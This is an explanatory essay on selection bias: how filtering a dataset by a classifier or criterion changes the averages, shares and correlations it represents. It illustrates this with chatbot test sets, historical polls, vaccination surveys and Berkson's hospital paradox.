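# How filtering a large dataset by a criterion changes the population it represents

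## What it means for a dataset to represent a population

Filtering a dataset means keeping the items that meet a criterion and discarding the rest. AI developers do this routinely because their raw collections are too large and too mixed to use whole. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used as training text, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and grew by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024). The filtered dataset differs from the original, usually on purpose. This becomes a problem when someone computes a figure on the remaining items and treats it as a fact about the whole collection or the world it came from.

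In an invented example, a company has a log of one million conversations between users and its chatbot, and it wants to know how a new model handles harmful requests. It runs a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) over the log and keeps the 20,000 conversations that the classifier flags. The new model writes a new reply to each, and reviewers judge 1,000 of the replies unacceptable. The company reports a failure rate of 5%.

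The 5% failure rate describes the 20,000 conversations that this classifier, at this setting, selected from this log. The 1,000 failures are 0.1% of the full million, but the failure rate for the million could be higher, because nobody tested the model on the other 980,000.

### From the world to the test set

The *target population* is the full set of items a claim is about. For this company, it might be every conversation users will have with the new model in its first month. The *frame* is the collection from which someone can draw items, which here is the log. The *filter* is the rule or classifier that keeps some items of the frame and drops the rest.

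A conversation in the target population can be lost at several stages before it reaches the final dataset. Suppose a woman in Lisbon asks the chatbot, in Portuguese, how much of her mother's heart medicine would be too much. Her question belongs to the target population as soon as she types it, but it enters the log only if the company stores it. She may have switched off her chat history, or her employer's contract may forbid storage. If the question is stored, a language filter may drop it for not being in English, or a deduplication step may drop it because forty other people asked nearly the same thing. The classifier may give it a middling score, just below the cut-off, because the question could come from a worried daughter or from someone who intends harm. Even if it is flagged, it may be left out of a random sample taken because the flagged set is too big for the reviewers, or a reviewer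 may put it aside as ambiguous.

An item's *selection probability* is the chance that the filter keeps it. A fixed cut-off gives each item a probability of either 0 or 1, while a filter that includes a random draw gives values in between. A group's *retention rate* is the share of its items that the filter keeps. If the log holds 50,000 Portuguese conversations and the filter keeps 250 of them, their retention rate is 0.5%, compared with 2% for the whole log.

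Survey researchers faced these losses long before chat logs existed. In the section *Representation* of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik describes the best-known failure, the American magazine *Literary Digest*'s poll before the 1936 presidential election. The target population was that year's voters. The frame was 10 million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, which during the Depression meant people who were richer than average. Only 24% of them returned their ballots, and supporters of the Republican, Alf Landon, were more likely to do so. From 2.4 million ballots, the magazine forecast a Landon victory, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Because the magazine had tried to reach everyone on its lists, the poll had no sampling error in the usual sense, the kind that a margin of error expresses. Its errors came from the frame and from who responded.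 A log of a million conversations can misrepresent its target population in the same ways, despite its size.

### Scores, thresholds and four ratios

Most filters have the same two parts, which Albalak and colleagues call a utility function and a selection mechanism. The utility function gives each item a number, and the selection mechanism turns that number into a decision. The number may be as simple as a character count or as complex as the estimated likelihood that a page comes from Wikipedia. If the mechanism needs a threshold, someone has to choose one, such as 0.9, above which every item is kept.

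Suppose 10,000 of the company's million conversations actually contain a harmful request. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier might sort them like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| No harmful request | 12,000 | 978,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that have the property (here 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that have the property (8,000 of 20,000, or 40%). *Recall* is the share of items with the property that the classifier flags (8,000 of 10,000, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of items without the property that the classifier flags (12,000 of 990,000, or about 1.2%).

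Recall is the filter's retention rate for harmful conversations, and the false positive rate is its retention rate for harmless ones. Precision is the prevalence of harmful conversations in the filtered test set, which is 40% here, compared with 1% in the original log.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might flag 60,000 conversations, 9,500 of them harmful. Recall would rise to 95% and precision would fall to about 16%. The same model's failure rate will probably change too, because the flagged set now contains a different mixture of conversations. Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are in the log. In a month with only 1,000 harmful requests in the million, the original threshold would still catch 80% of them, but precision would drop to about 6%.

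In practice, the company sees only the bottom row of the table. Filling in the rest requires people to label conversations. To find the 2,000 missed requests, someone has to read conversations that the classifier did not flag, of which about one in 490 is harmful.

### What people mean by "representative"

Whether the flagged conversations represent the log depends on what "represent" means, which statisticians have argued about for more than a century. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected uses of the word from newspapers, the sciences and statistics in three papers in 1979, and added a fourth paper on its history in 1980. They found nine meanings. Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, notes that they found more confusion as they moved towards the technical literature. In one common use, "representative" is only praise, meant to make the reader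 trust the data without evidence. Four of the other meanings are useful to anyone who filters data.

In the oldest sense of the term, a representative sample is a miniature of the population. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer put this idea to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, and some of his colleagues thought it dangerous to substitute a sample for a full count. Grafström and Schelin (2014) still use the idea in *How to Select Representative Samples*, where they describe such a sample as roughly a scaled-down version of the population. But a miniature has to match the population on particular variables. Ochsner repeats a calculation in which just eight ordinary survey variables, including sex, family size and income level, produce 57,600 combinations to fill. Chat logs also vary by language, topic, length and hour of the day. We can know that a dataset is a miniature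 only with respect to the variables someone has checked.

When developers filter text for "distribution matching", as Albalak and colleagues call it, they look for items that resemble a target they have chosen, such as Wikipedia articles. If they succeed, the filtered dataset is close to a miniature of that target, not of the web.

Coverage is a weaker requirement, met when every kind of item appears, in any proportion. Methods that remove near-duplicates to preserve variety are meant to achieve it, as are test sets with equal numbers from each group of users. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji called such test sets "user-representative" (cited in Chasalow and Levy, 2021, *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*). Equal numbers help show whether a system works for a small group, since a proportionate sample might include only a handful of its members. But the overall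 average of such a set means little until someone reweights the groups to their true proportions.

"Representative" can also mean typical. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, that Helen and Robert Lynd published in 1929. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but also a homogeneous, native-born one, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Muncie's growing Black population out of their results. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the country. A typical case can illustrate a population, but it doesn't show how much the population varies, and the choice of case reflects the chooser's ideas of what is normal.

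"Representative" can also describe the procedure for choosing a sample, as it does in random selection. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman granted that a "generally representative sample" was hard to define and proposed defining a representative *method* instead. In the theory that grew from his paper, each unit needs a known chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. A sample can therefore over-represent some groups by design and still support sound estimates, because the analyst can use the known chances to account for the imbalance.

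Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, give a strict definition for surveys. The people who answer are representative of the sample if everyone in the population has the same probability of answering, independently of everyone else. Nobody can test that, so they add a weaker condition for a single variable, which is that the average probability of answering must be the same in each of its categories. A filter meets this weaker condition if it keeps the same share of each group. The company's classifier keeps 80% of the harmful conversations and 1.2% of the others, so it fails the condition by a wide margin, as it is meant to.

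They also show that more data can make a sample less representative. In a 1998 Dutch survey, a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%. People with at least one parent born abroad made up 15.0% of the full sample, but 12.9% of respondents after one month and 12.5% after two.

Random selection guarantees accuracy only on average, so a particular draw can be poor. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends the older view that a representative sample is balanced on all relevant features. That is a fair demand when someone knows the relevant features. For other cases, the statistician Margaret Hogg, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, argued that only a random sample lets one reason from the features one has tested to those one cannot test. This argument seems decisive for a filtered log, because nobody has yet measured the features that matter most, such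 as whether the new model fails on a given entry.

Kruskal and Mosteller advised using "representative" only for probability sampling, and only with a clear description of the procedure. No classifier-filtered dataset meets that standard. Asked for a definition on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) doubted that a formal one existed and suggested that a sample is representative if it can usefully be used to represent the population, so the answer depends on the use. Chasalow and Levy reach a similar view and add that one usually has to say what a dataset is representative of. For example, a random tenth of the company's 20,000 flagged conversations would represent the flagged conversations very well, but the log hardly at all.

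OpenAI uses "representative" in different ways in its published safety reports. The *GPT-5* system card describes the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult test conversations, as "representative of production data". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a benchmark set of the same name as "representative of challenging examples from production data", and warns a few lines later that the set's error rates are not representative of average production traffic. The later wording is much better. The GPT-5.5 card also lists a separate group of evaluations with "Representative Prompts".

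### Three uses of a test set

Whether a dataset represents a population may depend on how it is used. People use test sets to estimate how often something happens, to compare models, or to find failures.

Estimation has the strictest requirements. A claim such as "the model fails in 0.2% of conversations" requires items with known selection probabilities, drawn from a sampling frame that covers the target population reasonably well. The company's 5% meets neither condition. Conversations below the classifier's threshold had no chance of selection, so examining the flagged ones more carefully will not show what the model does in the rest.

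Filtering often helps when comparing two models on the same items, but the resulting ranking may not hold for the full dataset. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5 card that recent models performed almost perfectly on its older standard test, so the test no longer registered small improvements. Harder items make those differences visible again. But suppose model A fails on 5% of the 20,000 flagged conversations and model B on 8%, while on the other 980,000 A fails 0.5% of the time and B 0.3%. A does better on the test set, but over the whole log it fails 5,900 times and B 4,540 times.

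A lopsided dataset works well for finding failures. A reviewer will find about 10 harmful requests in 1,000 random conversations from the log, and about 400 in 1,000 flagged ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes tests of this kind, using examples the company selected because they were likely to draw out bad responses. According to OpenAI, these tests show where the models can still improve. The same dataset can be used both to find failures and to count them if its conversations come from ordinary traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method in which an unreleased model rewrites replies in real conversations. Researchers then scan the results for new kinds of misbehaviour and count how often a known problem appears. Finding rare failures this way requires a great many ordinary conversations.

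From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer farmers to estimate the harvest for their whole neighbourhood. It valued them for their judgement, and they were good informants because they were unlike other farmers. In the 1920s, according to Chasalow and Levy, officials began asking each farmer to report only on his own farm. The difference that had made the volunteers useful then became a problem, because their farms were not average.

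Even as a search tool, though, a filter finds only what its criterion detects. In the company's log, 2,000 harmful requests fall below the threshold. If they share a feature, such as a language the classifier handles poorly or a phrasing absent from its training data, the test set will contain few or no examples of it.

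## How a filter shifts averages and proportions

A filter changes an average when it keeps some kinds of item at higher rates than others and those kinds differ in the measured quantity. The size of the change follows from simple arithmetic. No real company knows the outcome of every conversation, so the arithmetic is easiest to see in an invented case where we do.

Suppose the chatbot company's log of one million conversations contains two types. Type A, everyday requests such as recipes and emails, makes up 80% of the log, and the new model fails on 1% of them. Type B, medical and legal questions, makes up the other 20%, and the model fails on 5% of them. A filter meant to find difficult conversations keeps 10% of type A and 40% of type B.

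| | In the log | Failures in the log | Kept | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 800,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800 |
| Type B | 200,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 18,000 | 160,000 | 4,800 |

The model's true failure rate over the log is 1.8%, and its rate on the filtered set is 3.0%. In both sets it fails on 1% of type A conversations and 5% of type B, but type B makes up a fifth of the log and half of the filtered set.

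### The selection formula

Let p(x) be the share of the log made up of items of kind x, and let π(x) be the selection probability of such an item. The average of π over the whole log, written E[π], is the overall fraction that the filter keeps. The share of the log that is of kind x and also survives the filter is p(x)π(x). Dividing by the fraction kept turns this into a share of the filtered set:

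p(x | kept) = p(x) π(x) / E[π]

In the example, E[π] is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, so type B's share becomes 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.16 = 0.5. The filter changes this share only through the ratio of the two retention rates, so a stricter filter that kept 5% of type A and 20% of type B would halve the filtered dataset but leave the failure rate at 3.0%.

Now let Y be the quantity of interest, here 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the failure rate. Among the kept items the average of Y is E[πY] / E[π]. Subtracting the true average E[Y] gives the shift:

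shift = E[πY] / E[π] − E[Y] = (E[πY] − E[π]E[Y]) / E[π] = Cov(π, Y) / E[π]

The expression in the brackets is the definition of the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, E[πY] is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0048, and E[π]E[Y] is 0.16 × 0.018 = 0.00288. The covariance is therefore 0.00192, and dividing it by 0.16 gives 0.012, the 1.2 percentage points between 1.8% and 3.0%. (If the filter includes a random draw, this is the expected shift, and any one draw will land close to it when the dataset is large.)

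The shift is zero when selection is uncorrelated with the quantity measured. Suppose people typed 60% of the conversations of each type on a phone. The filtered set then holds 48,000 phone conversations of each type, which is still 60%. The same filter raised the failure rate by two thirds and multiplied type B's share by two and a half. Whether a filtered dataset is biased therefore depends on the quantity measured, and a company that checked only the phone share would miss the other two changes.

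Zero correlation also does not rule out a relationship. For example, a filter that kept mainly very short and very long conversations could leave the average length unchanged while removing nearly every conversation of ordinary length.

For a yes-or-no property, the formula is easier to use with odds (the share with the property divided by the share without it). The odds in the filtered set equal the odds in the log multiplied by the retention rate for items with the property divided by the rate for items without it. Type B starts at odds of 0.25, and the filter keeps it at four times the rate of type A, so its odds become 1, or half the set. The harm classifier in the previous section kept 80% of harmful conversations and 1.2% of the others, a ratio of 66, which is how a prevalence of 1% in the log became 40% in the test set. When a property is very rare, filtering multiplies its share by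 almost the whole ratio. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, that classifier would produce a set with about 66 harmful conversations in 10,000. A property that nearly every item already has can hardly become more common, however large the ratio.

### How little 160,000 items can be worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote this error in a form that separates the quality of a dataset from its size. The identity in Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, is:

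error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the dataset, and σ is the standard deviation of Y across the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, across the population, between Y and a variable that equals 1 for items in the dataset and 0 for all others.

The identity follows from the covariance formula because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the square root above. The result is exact for any dataset, whether chance, a classifier or the respondents decided what to include, as long as the recorded values of Y are correct.

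In the example, f is 0.16, so √((1 − f)/f) is 2.29. For a yes-or-no quantity, σ is the square root of the rate times one minus the rate, here √(0.018 × 0.982), or 0.133. The error is 0.012, so ρ is 0.012 / (2.29 × 0.133), or about 0.039.

A correlation of 0.039 is large for this purpose, although it looks negligible. Under simple random sampling, ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population, so a typical ρ for a million conversations is about 0.001. The filter's ρ is 39 times as large. Meng also points out that ρ often cannot get close to 1 when Y is a yes-or-no quantity. If the filter had kept all 18,000 failures and filled its other 142,000 places with successes, the failure rate would have been 11.25% and ρ only 0.31.

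ρ is easier to judge when converted to an *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample with the same expected squared error as the dataset. A random sample of m conversations has an expected squared error of about σ²/m, and setting that equal to 0.012² gives an m of about 123. Meng's general formula, f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², gives the same number. So for estimating the failure rate, the 160,000 filtered conversations are no better than 123 random ones, which would contain about two failures on average.

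The usual margin of error does not reflect this. Computed from 160,000 items, it is about 0.08 percentage points, so the company would report a 95% confidence interval of 2.9% to 3.1%, while the truth is 1.8%. More data of the same kind makes the interval more misleading, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the log grew to 100 million conversations with the same mixture and the same filter, the interval would be a tenth as wide but still centered on 3%, and the effective sample size would still be 123.

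His own example is the 2016 US presidential election. He used a large election survey to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's voters were very slightly under-represented. With that ρ, an estimate of Trump's share based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one based on about 400 randomly chosen people.

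Meng could calculate ρ because he knew the actual election result. The dataset alone gives no direct information about ρ, because every item in it has a 1 and there are no zeros for comparison. The 0.039 in the example was also calculated from a known error. The identity explains how a small imbalance can cause a large error, but a company with only its filtered set cannot use it to calculate the size of that error.

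### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Statisticians had a rare chance to check large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against an outside count, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected reports of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared the CDC's figures with three online surveys of American adults.

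| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Overestimate of first doses, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | Households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

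If the CDC's figures were off by 5% in either direction, the errors would be 14 to 20 percentage points for Delphi–Facebook, 11 to 17 for Household Pulse, and 1 to 7 for Axios–Ipsos. The confidence intervals of Axios–Ipsos, the smallest survey, contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. By Meng's formula, the Delphi–Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April.

Education explains part of the error. Even after weighting, Delphi–Facebook's sample had nearly 20 percentage points too few adults without a college degree, and these adults were less likely to have had a dose. But Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May, so the people who answered must also have differed in some other way from those who did not. Bradley and colleagues suggest political allegiance and living in the countryside,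 neither of which the two big surveys used in their weights.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found that the Facebook survey in India, with about 25,000 responses a week, had a median error of 39 points. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people, designed as a probability sample, was still off by 16 points. The effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with a benchmark and found statistically significant errors in 29, of which 24 were too high and five too low.

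### The reply from the survey's researchers

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani belong to the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, which designed the Delphi–Facebook survey and ran it in the United States. Before the *Nature* article appeared, they responded to a preprint of it in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agree that their survey overestimated vaccination, but dispute what the data defect correlation measures and how much the error matters for the survey's purpose.

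On measurement, they argue that Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, so their ρ included measurement errors as well as selection errors. They give two invented cases in which half the population is vaccinated. In one, an intimidating interviewer visits a random sample, and everyone claims to be vaccinated. The calculated ρ is large, though the selection was unbiased. In the other, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and answer no. The survey's estimate is 50%, which is correct, so the calculated ρ is nearly zero despite the extreme selection bias.

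This objection seems right, and Bradley and colleagues concede the main point in the methods section of their *Nature* article. They say that their ρ includes errors from question wording, which makes it a general index of data quality rather than strictly a correlation. Reinhart and Tibshirani reject even this broader interpretation when the answers are systematically wrong. The surveys did differ in wording. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that this made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated, but nobody had tested the different wordings on the same people.

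A test set for a chatbot has the same weakness. Suppose the filter in our example still selects the same 160,000 conversations, but the company's automatic grader wrongly fails 1% of the acceptable replies. The reported failure rate rises from 3.0% to 4.0%, and the ρ calculated from the total error rises from 0.039 to 0.071.

They argue that the survey was meant for tracking trends and comparing places. The Delphi Group built it to detect local rises in symptoms, and a steady bias need not prevent that. For vaccination, they compared the survey's ranking of the states with the CDC's, using Kendall's rank correlation (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones). The correlation was low in late March, when most adults were not yet eligible and state rates lay between 20% and 40%, but it reached 0.8 by early May as the gaps between states widened. In a simulation, a random sample would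 need nearly 4,000 people to match even the low March correlation, and between 15,000 and more than 70,000 at other times. An effective sample size of 10 or 20 can't be right for this task, since 20 people cannot rank 50 states. Bradley and colleagues report similar correlations, 0.31 in March and 0.78 in May.

Yang and colleagues later calculated effective sample sizes for several quantities from the same US survey. Between February and May 2021, the median was 15 for the share of adults vaccinated, but about 10,000 for the week-to-week change in that share and about 2,000 for the difference between women and men, although the survey understated that difference.

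A simple model used by Reinhart and Tibshirani shows why a survey can estimate levels poorly but changes much better. Two groups each make up half the population. Members of one group are twice as likely to be vaccinated as members of the other and four times as likely to answer the survey (2% against 0.5%). When the groups' vaccination rates are 20% and 10%, the true average is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When the rates have risen to 80% and 40%, the true average is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12 even though each group's response rate has stayed the same. The data defect correlation also rises, so someone who read it as a measure of the survey's quality would wrongly conclude that the sampling had deteriorated.

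In the same model, however, the survey shows a rise of 54 points when the true rise is 45. The direction and timing are right, but the amount is a fifth too high. In *Nature*, Bradley and colleagues criticize both big surveys for overestimating how fast uptake grew. Yang and colleagues' figures are also consistent with this criticism. Their median error for a week's change was 0.7 points, which is far smaller than the error in the level. But US uptake took about four months to approach 50%, or roughly 3 points a week, so 0.7 points is a sizeable part of the weekly change.

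Even the direction of a change is reliable in filtered data only if the groups change in the same direction. If a chatbot update cut failures on type B but raised them on type A, the failure rate could fall in the filtered set while rising over the whole log, the same reversal as in the earlier comparison of two models. The vaccination surveys still showed the right direction because uptake was rising in almost every group.

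### Selection on inputs and selection on outcomes

In the million-conversation example, the filter looked only at the type of conversation, which is part of the input to the model. Selection on inputs changes how many items of each kind there are, but leaves the outcome rate within each kind alone:

p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x)

The kept type-A conversations still fail 1% of the time and the kept type-B conversations 5%. If we know that the log is 80% A and 20% B, we can recover the true rate as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. This is the simplest case of undoing a shift with weights. Reinhart and Tibshirani's model is also of this kind, since only a person's group affects whether they answer.

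The equation does not hold when the filter selects on outcomes. Suppose the company keeps only conversations that users complained about, and that for both types, users complain about 60% of failures and 10% of acceptable replies. Of type A, the company keeps 4,800 failures and 79,200 acceptable replies, a failure rate of 5.7%. Of type B, it keeps 6,000 failures and 19,000 acceptable replies, a rate of 24%. The overall rate is 9.9%. Giving the two types their true shares of 80% and 20% only lowers it to 9.4%, more than five times the correct figure. To correct the estimate, the company would need to know how much more often people complain about failures than about acceptable replies, which it can't learn from the complaints alone.

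In their methods section, Bradley and colleagues give a more extreme example, comparing two surveys that each reach 1% of a population to ask about a yes-or-no property. In the first, people with and without the property are equally likely to answer. In the second, by their formula, about 2% of people without the property answer, but only about 0.016% of people with it do. The expected squared error is over 600 times as large in the second survey, although the two datasets are the same size and would look equally complete.

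In practice, the line between selecting on inputs and selecting on outcomes depends on what the analyst has recorded. A classifier that reads only the user's message, not the new model's reply, selects on inputs. But it reads the whole message, while the analyst may have recorded only "type B". If the classifier is more likely to keep questions about overdoses than questions about leases, and the model handles overdoses worse, the kept type-B conversations will fail more than 5% of the time. To the analyst, this looks the same as selection on outcomes. Household Pulse may have had the same problem. If rural people were less likely both to respond and to have had a dose, weighting by education and race would not remove that part of the error.

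### What a reported share is a share of

Filtering also changes the denominator of every percentage that follows. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its chatbot Claude, is a good example because it documents each step. The researchers began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. To find conversations that values could influence, they had a language model judge whether Claude's replies relied mainly on facts or required significant interpretation. They kept only the second kind, which they call subjective, leaving 308,210 conversations, or 44.0%.

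"Values in the Wild" reports that the most common value was "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the subjective conversations. That is about 72,000 conversations, or 10.3% of the original 700,000. The share for the whole sample could be higher, because nobody looked for values in the 391,790 conversations that the filter removed. If Claude expressed helpfulness in all of them, the share would be 66.3%. Anthropic describes the removed conversations as purely factual or otherwise unlikely to include values, which would put the true share towards the lower end of this range. This is less clear for "accuracy", which appeared in 5.3% of the subjective conversations, because a factual answer might well express it.

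The filter is sensible for studying how Claude's values vary with the task, and Huang and colleagues label their figures correctly. But the 23.4% figure applies only to the filtered conversations, so it shouldn't be quoted as a share of everything people discuss with Claude. The paper also uses a different denominator for its broad categories. Practical and epistemic values make up over half of all value expressions, but an average conversation contained four expressions, so this figure isn't a share of conversations.

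The filter also depended on Claude's replies, so it selected partly on outcomes. If a later model answered the same questions with more facts and less interpretation, some conversations would drop out of the subjective set. A change in the share for "helpfulness" would then reflect changes in both the values expressed and which conversations qualified.

A study can change its denominator more than once. For an analysis of the personal guidance people seek from Claude, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users to get roughly 639,000, and used a classifier to find about 38,000 that asked for guidance, or 5.9% of the 639,000. If the filter for unique users kept one conversation per person, someone with ten conversations in the sample counts no more than someone with one, and the 5.9% describes users more than traffic. If the heaviest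 users come mostly for help with code, guidance would make up less than 5.9% of all conversations.

Anthropic's follow-up to *Values in the Wild* used 309,815 subjective conversations, almost as many as the original study, but drew about 5,000 from each pairing of three models with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Because these groups are roughly equal in size, a plain average over the dataset doesn't describe ordinary traffic.

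## How a filter changes correlations and reduces variety

A filter can change the correlation between two properties as well as their averages. It can create a correlation between properties that are unrelated in the log, and it can weaken or reverse one that exists there. The items that pass the filter can also be less varied than the log as a whole.

### Berkson's hospital

In the 1940s, some doctors removed gall bladders to treat diabetes because they believed that diabetes and inflammation of the gall bladder (cholecystitis) were connected. Joseph Berkson, who led the medical statistics division at the Mayo Clinic, warned in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) that hospital records could make unrelated diseases look related.

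In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey works through a simplified version of his argument. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, and neither disease makes the other more likely. Each disease gives a person a 5% chance of appearing in the hospital sample. Someone with both has a 9.75% chance, since either disease can put them in the sample, and someone with neither has a 1% chance.

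| In the hospital sample | Cholecystitis | No cholecystitis | Share with cholecystitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 29 | 485 | 5.7% |
| No diabetes | 1,485 | 9,603 | 13.4% |

In the population, 3% of people have cholecystitis, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, people without diabetes are more than twice as likely to have cholecystitis as people with diabetes. A patient without diabetes must be in the hospital for some other reason, and cholecystitis is a fairly likely one.

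Admission to hospital is a *collider* here, meaning a variable that two others influence. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a bell that rings whenever at least one of two tossed coins lands heads. The tosses are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads.

### Toxic prompts and failed replies

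The same thing happens in chat logs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a toxic prompt, 100 contain a failed reply, and the two are independent, so 10 contain both. The company builds a review set from every conversation that contains at least one of the two.

| | Failed reply | Acceptable reply | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate in the review set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompt | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
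| No toxic prompt | 90 | 810, all dropped | 10% | 100% |

The correlation between toxic prompts and failures is zero in the log and −0.9 among the 190 conversations in the review set. An analyst with only the review set might conclude that toxic prompts make the model less likely to fail. The effect is stronger for rarer properties. When two independent properties each occur in a share q of items, keeping only the items with at least one of them gives a correlation of exactly −(1 − q). The correlation is −0.5 for the coins and −0.99 for two properties that each occur in 1% of conversations.

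Most filters are less absolute, and for those Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give an exact rule. It uses the odds ratio, which here is the odds of failure for toxic prompts divided by the odds for other prompts. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. Let π₁₁ be the selection probability of an item with both properties, π₀₀ that of an item with neither, and π₁₀ and π₀₁ those of items with only one. For two yes-or-no properties, their rule becomes:

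odds ratio among kept items = odds ratio in the log × (π₁₁ × π₀₀) / (π₁₀ × π₀₁)

Suppose the filter keeps 64% of conversations with both a toxic prompt and a failure, 40% of those with only one of the two, and 4% of those with neither. The fraction is then (0.64 × 0.04) / (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.16. In the kept set, the failure rate is 15% for toxic prompts and 53% for the rest, and the correlation between toxic prompts and failure is −0.38.

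When the two effects on selection multiply, the fraction equals 1 and filtering leaves the odds ratio unchanged. In Downey's hospital, each disease makes admission five times as likely, so for the effects to multiply, having both would have to make it 25 times as likely, a probability of 25%. The actual probability is only 9.75%, so the correlation is negative. A probability above 25% would have made it positive.

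Selecting on outcomes therefore does not always distort a relationship. In the previous section's complaint example, the chance of a complaint depended only on whether the reply failed, so the odds ratio for failure between the two types of conversation was 5.2 both before and after filtering. But the ratio of the failure rates fell from 5 to 4.2, as expected from Gkatzionis and colleagues' results for risk ratios.

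Filtering can also push correlations upward in real data. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* summarizes a 1979 test by David Sackett, who measured the association between respiratory and locomotor disease in random samples of the general population and among people who had recently been in hospital. The odds ratio was 1.06 in the population and 4.06 among the hospitalized. By the rule above, having both diseases must have raised the chance of admission to nearly four times what multiplying their separate effects would give.

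How much this matters depends on how strong the selection is. Munafò and colleagues ran simulations loosely based on UK Biobank, a British health study that invited about 9 million people and recruited about 500,000. Two traits affected whether a simulated person joined, and a genetic score influenced one of them but was unrelated to the other. In one of the stronger settings, where the score had a correlation of 0.2 with the trait it influenced, none of 100 confidence intervals for the score's association with the other trait contained the true value of zero. The average error was only 0.006 standard deviations, but with half a million people the intervals were narrow enough to exclude zero. In the weakest setting, 97 of the 100 intervals contained zero.

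They also found a possible case in a birth cohort from south-west England. A genetic score for smoking was unrelated to having a degree among 7,046 mothers (odds ratio 1.01), but the odds ratio was 1.20 among 791 mothers in a smaller study that required DNA samples from several dates. Mothers with degrees were more likely to be in the smaller study and smokers were less likely, which fits the explanation. However, the two confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain some or all of the difference.

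Filters that add up several scores have the same problem. Among about 1,400 young Americans, Downey found a correlation of 0.73 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, a college admission test. Among the 95 whose total was at least 1,320, the correlation was −0.33. Among those with totals from 1,200 up to 1,300, it was −0.84, because when the total hardly varies, a higher score on one part must come with a lower score on the other. A test set that drops the easiest and hardest items based on a combined score keeps a similar band of totals.

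### A grader checked only on hard cases

A filter that selects on only one of two properties cannot create a correlation where there was none, but it usually weakens an existing one by narrowing the first property's range. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. Let r be the correlation before selection, and let u be the standard deviation of the selected property after the filter divided by its standard deviation before. The correlation afterwards is:

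r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If both properties are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the part of the second that the first predicts has a standard deviation of r, and the unpredictable remainder has a variance of 1 − r². The filter shrinks the predictable part's standard deviation to ru and leaves the remainder unchanged. The new correlation is ru divided by the second property's new standard deviation.

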